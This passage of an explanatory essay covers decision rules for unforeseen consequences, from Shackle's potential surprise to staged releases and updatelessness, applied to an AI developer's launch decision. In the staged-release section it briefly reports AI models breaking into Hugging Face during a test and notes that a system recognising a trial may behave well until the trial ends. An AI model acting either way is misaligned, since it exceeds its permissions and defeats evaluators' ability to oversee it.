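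Walker and Dietz give the example of a policymaker considering wind farms, which avoid carbon dioxide emissions, and pouring iron into the ocean to feed plankton that absorb the gas. She can compare how well she understands each option. The developer would have to make the same comparison between a world with her system and a world in which she holds it back, and she doesn't necessarily understand the second better.

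### Precaution when waiting is also uncertain

Other models build in more caution. According to Walker and Dietz, Alon (2015) adds one unforeseen state and assumes that each option's consequence in that state would be as bad as its worst consequence in any listed state. If the unforeseen state has a probability of 0.2, launching is worth 4 + 0.2 × (−30) = −2 and waiting is worth 0.

But waiting does well here only because the developer has listed no bad outcomes for it. Suppose she adds a probability of 0.01 that a rival will launch a harmful system while she waits, with a utility of −40. This alone lowers the value of waiting by only 0.4. But −40 is now also the payoff of waiting in the unforeseen state, which lowers its value by another 8. Waiting is then worth −8.4, and under this rule she should launch. The rule tends to give a lower value to whichever option she has examined most carefully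 for dangers.

Grant and Quiggin, whose rule of thumb was to expect surprises from environmental interventions to be bad, have defended a precautionary principle for people with limited awareness. In their 2015 model, as Walker and Dietz summarise it, a person sorts options by whether they could bring unfavourable surprises, favourable ones or neither. She strictly prefers options that could not bring an unfavourable surprise. The advantage is that she only has to judge which options could surprise her badly, not how badly.

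Under the principle, she should wait if waiting carries no such threat. If a rival might do something unforeseen in the meantime, waiting belongs in the same group as launching, and the principle gives her no reason to prefer either. A developer who applied the principle only to launching would be assuming that waiting is safe because it is familiar.

*Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, addresses this problem. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some chain of events nobody can foresee. Not building it might too, and there is no reason to think either more likely, so the planners can ignore the possibility. Introducing a new species of earthworm is different because it creates much more uncertainty than leaving the soil alone.

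Hansson considers this asymmetry necessary but not sufficient for unknown dangers to deserve serious attention. He also asks whether the action is of a new kind, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as the atmosphere, whose balance people might be unable to restore.

These questions are more useful to the developer than a general instruction to be careful, because they apply to waiting as well as launching. If no one else is close to building a similar system, launching is the more novel option and the harder one to contain, so she has good reason to treat its unknowns as worse. If a rival will launch something similar next month, most of the novelty will arrive whether or not she launches. She can use Hansson's questions to judge which option's unknowns deserve more weight, but not to decide how much known benefit to give up to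 avoid them.

### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to replace probability itself. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (2026) explains Shackle's theory and recommends it to risk analysts, who have long known that they can't foresee every scenario. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who refuses to trust any risk analysis because its author hasn't thought of the scenarios that matter. They answered with a catch-all for those scenarios, but acknowledged that nobody knows what probability to give it.

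People may also give it too little. Someone who estimates the chance of being late tomorrow will often choose a lower figure than if they estimated the chances of oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend separately and added them up. Derbyshire calls this catch-all underestimation bias. If the developer's 0.2 is a single guess about everything she has missed, it may be too low for the same reason.

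Shackle instead asks how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred, given how the world looks to her now. She might use a scale from 0, for perfectly possible, to 10, for what she considers impossible. The numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total. The developer could give the benefit 0, the break-ins 4 and the catch-all 1. When she thinks of theft, she can give it 3 and leave the other numbers as they are, whereas giving it a probability would mean lowering the probability of something else. If thinking of theft changes her view of the break-ins, she can revise that number too.

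To choose, she works through five steps:

1. Imagine the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Give each outcome a degree of surprise.
3. Estimate the gain or loss it would bring.
4. For each option, find the gain and the loss that most command attention, considering both their size and how surprising they would be.
5. Compare these pairs, and choose the option with the most attractive combination.

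In Derbyshire's illustration, an entrepreneur considers investing $5,000. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. She would find the most striking loss and gain for every other investment open to her and compare the pairs.

The theory solves the problem of how much probability to reserve for the unknown, but the third step brings back the problem of what value to give it. "Something I haven't thought of" has a degree of surprise but no definite gain or loss, so the developer can't tell whether it should be the loss she focuses on. If she imagines the worst, it will be the loss she focuses on for both launching and waiting, because an unforeseen consequence of either wouldn't surprise her much.

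Giving up addition also has a drawback. Suppose launching could go wrong in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.05. The probability that something goes wrong is then one half. In Shackle's theory, a failure of any kind is only as surprising as the least surprising of the ten, so the other nine add nothing to the assessed danger.

Potential surprise may be more useful for extending the list. In a randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues, people developing scenarios gave less extreme answers when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values than when asked for surprising ones. A developer could therefore ask her colleagues what would surprise them, even if she then uses probabilities to decide.

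### Paying to keep a choice open

All these rules treat the launch as a single decision. In practice, she may be able to begin, see what happens and then stop.

The economist David Kreps studied the value of such freedom in 1979. Imagine booking a table for next week at one of three restaurants. The first serves only fish, the second only steak and the third both. Someone who would choose fish today may still prefer the third restaurant, because next week they might want steak. Kreps proved that if a person's ranking of menus meets two conditions, they act as though maximising

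$$V(M) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\max_{a \in M} U(a,s)$$

where $M$ is the menu and each $s$ is a way their preferences might turn out. The first condition is that a longer menu is never worse. The second is that if an addition is worthless to one menu, it is also worthless to any longer menu that contains it.

In 1992, Kreps proposed this as a model of people who expect contingencies they can't foresee. They don't have to describe what might change their minds, because an economist can infer a set of states from the menus they prefer. In this model, people can reasonably give something up for flexibility when they suspect that their list of contingencies is incomplete. But like the theorem about the catch-all's utility, the model assumes that they already know how much the flexibility is worth to them, which a developer may still have to work out.

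Suppose the catch-all for launching has a probability of 0.2 and a value of −40, while waiting is worth 0. A direct launch is worth 4 + 0.2 × (−40) = −4, so she should wait if those are her only options. Now suppose she can first release the system to a small group, at a cost of 1. If the unknown is bad, this trial reveals it with probability $r$, and she cancels the launch, which brings her back to 0. Otherwise she goes ahead. The staged release is worth

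$$4 - 1 + 0.2\,(1-r)(-40) = 8r - 5$$

With $r$ = 0.8, this is 1.4. The staged release beats a direct launch if $r$ is above 0.125 and beats waiting if it is above 0.625. At $r$ = 0.8, the trial is worth up to 2.4 to her.

The trial also reduces how much she needs to know about the catch-all. If the catch-all's value is $m$ instead of −40, the staged release with $r$ = 0.8 is worth 3 + 0.04$m$ when $m$ is negative, which is better than waiting as long as $m$ is above −75. A direct launch is better than waiting only if $m$ is above −20. A developer who can say only that $m$ is between −60 and 0 can't tell whether a direct launch is better than waiting, but she can tell that the staged release is.

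The calculation assumes that she can undo the trial and that the small version shows what the full one will do, but either assumption may be wrong.

| Assumption, with $r$ = 0.8 before any change | Value of the staged release | Better than waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial is reversible and representative | 1.4 | Yes |
| A quarter of any harm the trial reveals has already happened and can't be undone | −0.2 | No |
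| Half of the bad surprises appear only at full scale | −1.8 | No |
| False alarms cancel a tenth of the launches that had no bad surprise in store | 1.0 | Yes |

Both assumptions are doubtful for a capable AI system. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. A harm such as widespread dependence may not exist among a few hundred users, and a system that recognises a trial may behave well until the trial is over. A developer can reduce the risk of harm during a trial by isolating the system, but the more she isolates it, the less the trial resembles the full launch.

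She also needs an estimate of $r$. Past trials provide some evidence, because she can count the bad surprises they caught and the ones that appeared only later. If some surprises were never discovered, that count will make the trials look better than they were.

Waiting doesn't always keep the choice open either. When Covid reached the United Kingdom in early 2020, the government spent about two weeks modelling its spread before ordering a strict quarantine. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. After the delay, the government could still order a quarantine, but it could no longer contain the outbreak with little harm. If a developer's delay lets a rival set the terms on which everyone uses the technology, her option to launch next year may be worth much less than launching now.

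### Plans that can't be complete

A staged release is a simple contingent plan, with one instruction for each result the trial might have. In the standard theory, a person could extend such a plan to cover everything that might happen and then carry it out. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, shows why someone who expects her awareness to grow can't design a complete plan that is sure to remain the best.

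In one of her examples, a person has two actions and knows of only one possible consequence. In each period, each action leads to a consequence she already knows or to something new. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities after the first period. If nothing new has turned up, there are again 4 in the second. If one new consequence has, she now knows of two and still allows for something else, so there are 3 × 3 = 9. If both actions have led to something new, there are 4 × 4 = 16. The total number of histories after two periods is

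$$4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38$$

After three periods it is 618. An ordinary event tree that splits into four branches each time would have only 16 and 64.

The main difficulty is that many of the branches contain only the label "something new", and the person can't yet tell one unknown consequence from another. She can therefore plan to stop if something new happens, but she can't plan to stop for one discovery and continue after another. The number of branches is a lesser problem, since a computer could store them.

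Vierø replaces the complete plan with the best plan the person can describe. In making it, the person estimates how they will value consequences they haven't discovered, and they revise the plan when they discover one. Their choices are consistent looking forward, since they expect to follow the plan. They may later abandon it but still think it was right given what they were aware of at the time.

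The developer should therefore plan who will decide and how quickly they could stop the release, as well as what they will do about the dangers she can name. An instruction such as "expand to all users after 30 days unless one of these five things happens" is complete only if the list includes every event that should stop the expansion.

Vierø keeps the set of actions fixed, so people in her model discover new consequences but never new options. The model therefore doesn't cover a developer who finds, halfway through the trial, a cheap way to repair a fault, which would give her one more reason to revise her plan.

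### Agents that learn from unknown states

A decision maker who can try repeatedly may be able to learn what she was initially unaware of. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, prove a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A "state" is a situation the program can be in, such as a position on a map. The program estimates the value of each state it is aware of, but sometimes an action takes it to a state it was unaware of.

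Zhu and colleagues let the program give a newly discovered state the average value of the states it already knows, then refine that estimate with experience. They measure its performance by regret, which here means the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. They show that, with everything else fixed, regret grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of attempts. The limit on the average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly halving when the number of attempts quadruples.

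This guarantee rests on the homeland condition, which is that, with high probability, no unknown state is more valuable than the average known one. The program explores by choosing whatever could still turn out best, so its first estimate of a state mustn't be too low. If an unknown state were much better than average, the program might underrate it and never go back to learn its true value.

It is a pessimistic assumption about the unknown, and it serves the same purpose in the proof as a value for the catch-all does in the launch table. The program also returns to the same starting point after every attempt and can lose only a limited amount in each. A company testing software on simulated customers might be in a similar position. A developer considering an irreversible launch gets only one attempt, so a guarantee about the average over thousands of attempts doesn't apply.

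Learning can fail even when attempts are unlimited. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies people who act on beliefs about what causes what and revise them when the evidence doesn't fit. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras, some escape, and the snake population grows. The governor had never considered breeding, but in this case he can correct his beliefs because the result plainly contradicts them.

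Their other main example is an invented tribe that prays before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun won't rise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never finds out that it is wrong. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that seems best produces only evidence that agrees with the beliefs behind it.

A developer who waits every year because she believes a launch would be disastrous is in a similar position. She would expect each year of waiting to be quiet whether she was right or wrong. This is a reason to look for a test whose result would depend on whether she is right, and which would do little harm if she is. It isn't a reason to launch, because unlike the tribe, she may well be right.

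Halpern and colleagues then add people who suspect that their causal beliefs are incomplete. Each action $a$ has a probability $\xi(a)$ of leading to something the person can't explain, and $v^*$ is her guess at what such a discovery would be worth. Leaving aside the value of later choices, she values the action at

$$\xi(a)\,v^* + \big(1-\xi(a)\big) \times (\text{expected utility if nothing inexplicable happens})$$

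For the launch, with $\xi$ = 0.2, this is 0.2$v^*$ + 0.8 × 5, the same expression as before with $v^*$ in place of the catch-all's utility. The model describes how suspecting a gap affects what people try and learn, but people still need a value for the unknown.

### Keeping a commitment after a discovery

Revising a plan after every discovery has a drawback when others can predict the revisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem for advanced AI systems that might rush to make binding commitments before their rivals do. An agent is updateless if it follows the policy that looked best from its starting point, even after learning things that make another action look better. The paper considers what such an agent should do when it discovers a possibility it hadn't thought of at the start.

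The essay uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against an opponent who moves first and can predict perfectly how she will respond. If he keeps going and she swerves, she gets −1. If neither swerves, she gets −10. If he swerves and she keeps going, she gets 0. An ordinary opponent will swerve if he predicts that she never will, so at first her best policy is never to swerve.

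Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy and never swerve. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 0.2 from the start.

| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve if he keeps going | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She now thinks the second policy was the better one in advance, and it remains better whenever the probability of a crazy opponent is above 0.1. But an ordinary opponent who knows she reasons this way can exploit her willingness to learn by deliberately not swerving, which makes her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She could prevent this by refusing to reconsider, but then she would be following a policy that she now thinks was worse from the start.

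The essay concludes that no policy can always be both optimal in advance and safe from this kind of exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers optimality in advance, because avoiding exploitation matters only as one part of doing well overall. That preference seems right in the example, where never swerving leaves Alice worse off by 1 on average. It is less clearly right when she expects to play often against people who know how she thinks, since a reputation for giving way would change how they behave.

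A competitor could use the same tactic on a developer by describing an alarming possibility shortly before her launch. Committing in advance to ignore late objections would protect her from the tactic, but she would also ignore a colleague who had just thought of the risk of theft. Unlike Alice, who must respond before she can learn more about her opponent, the developer can take a few days to find out whether the danger is real, unless the launch can't be delayed.
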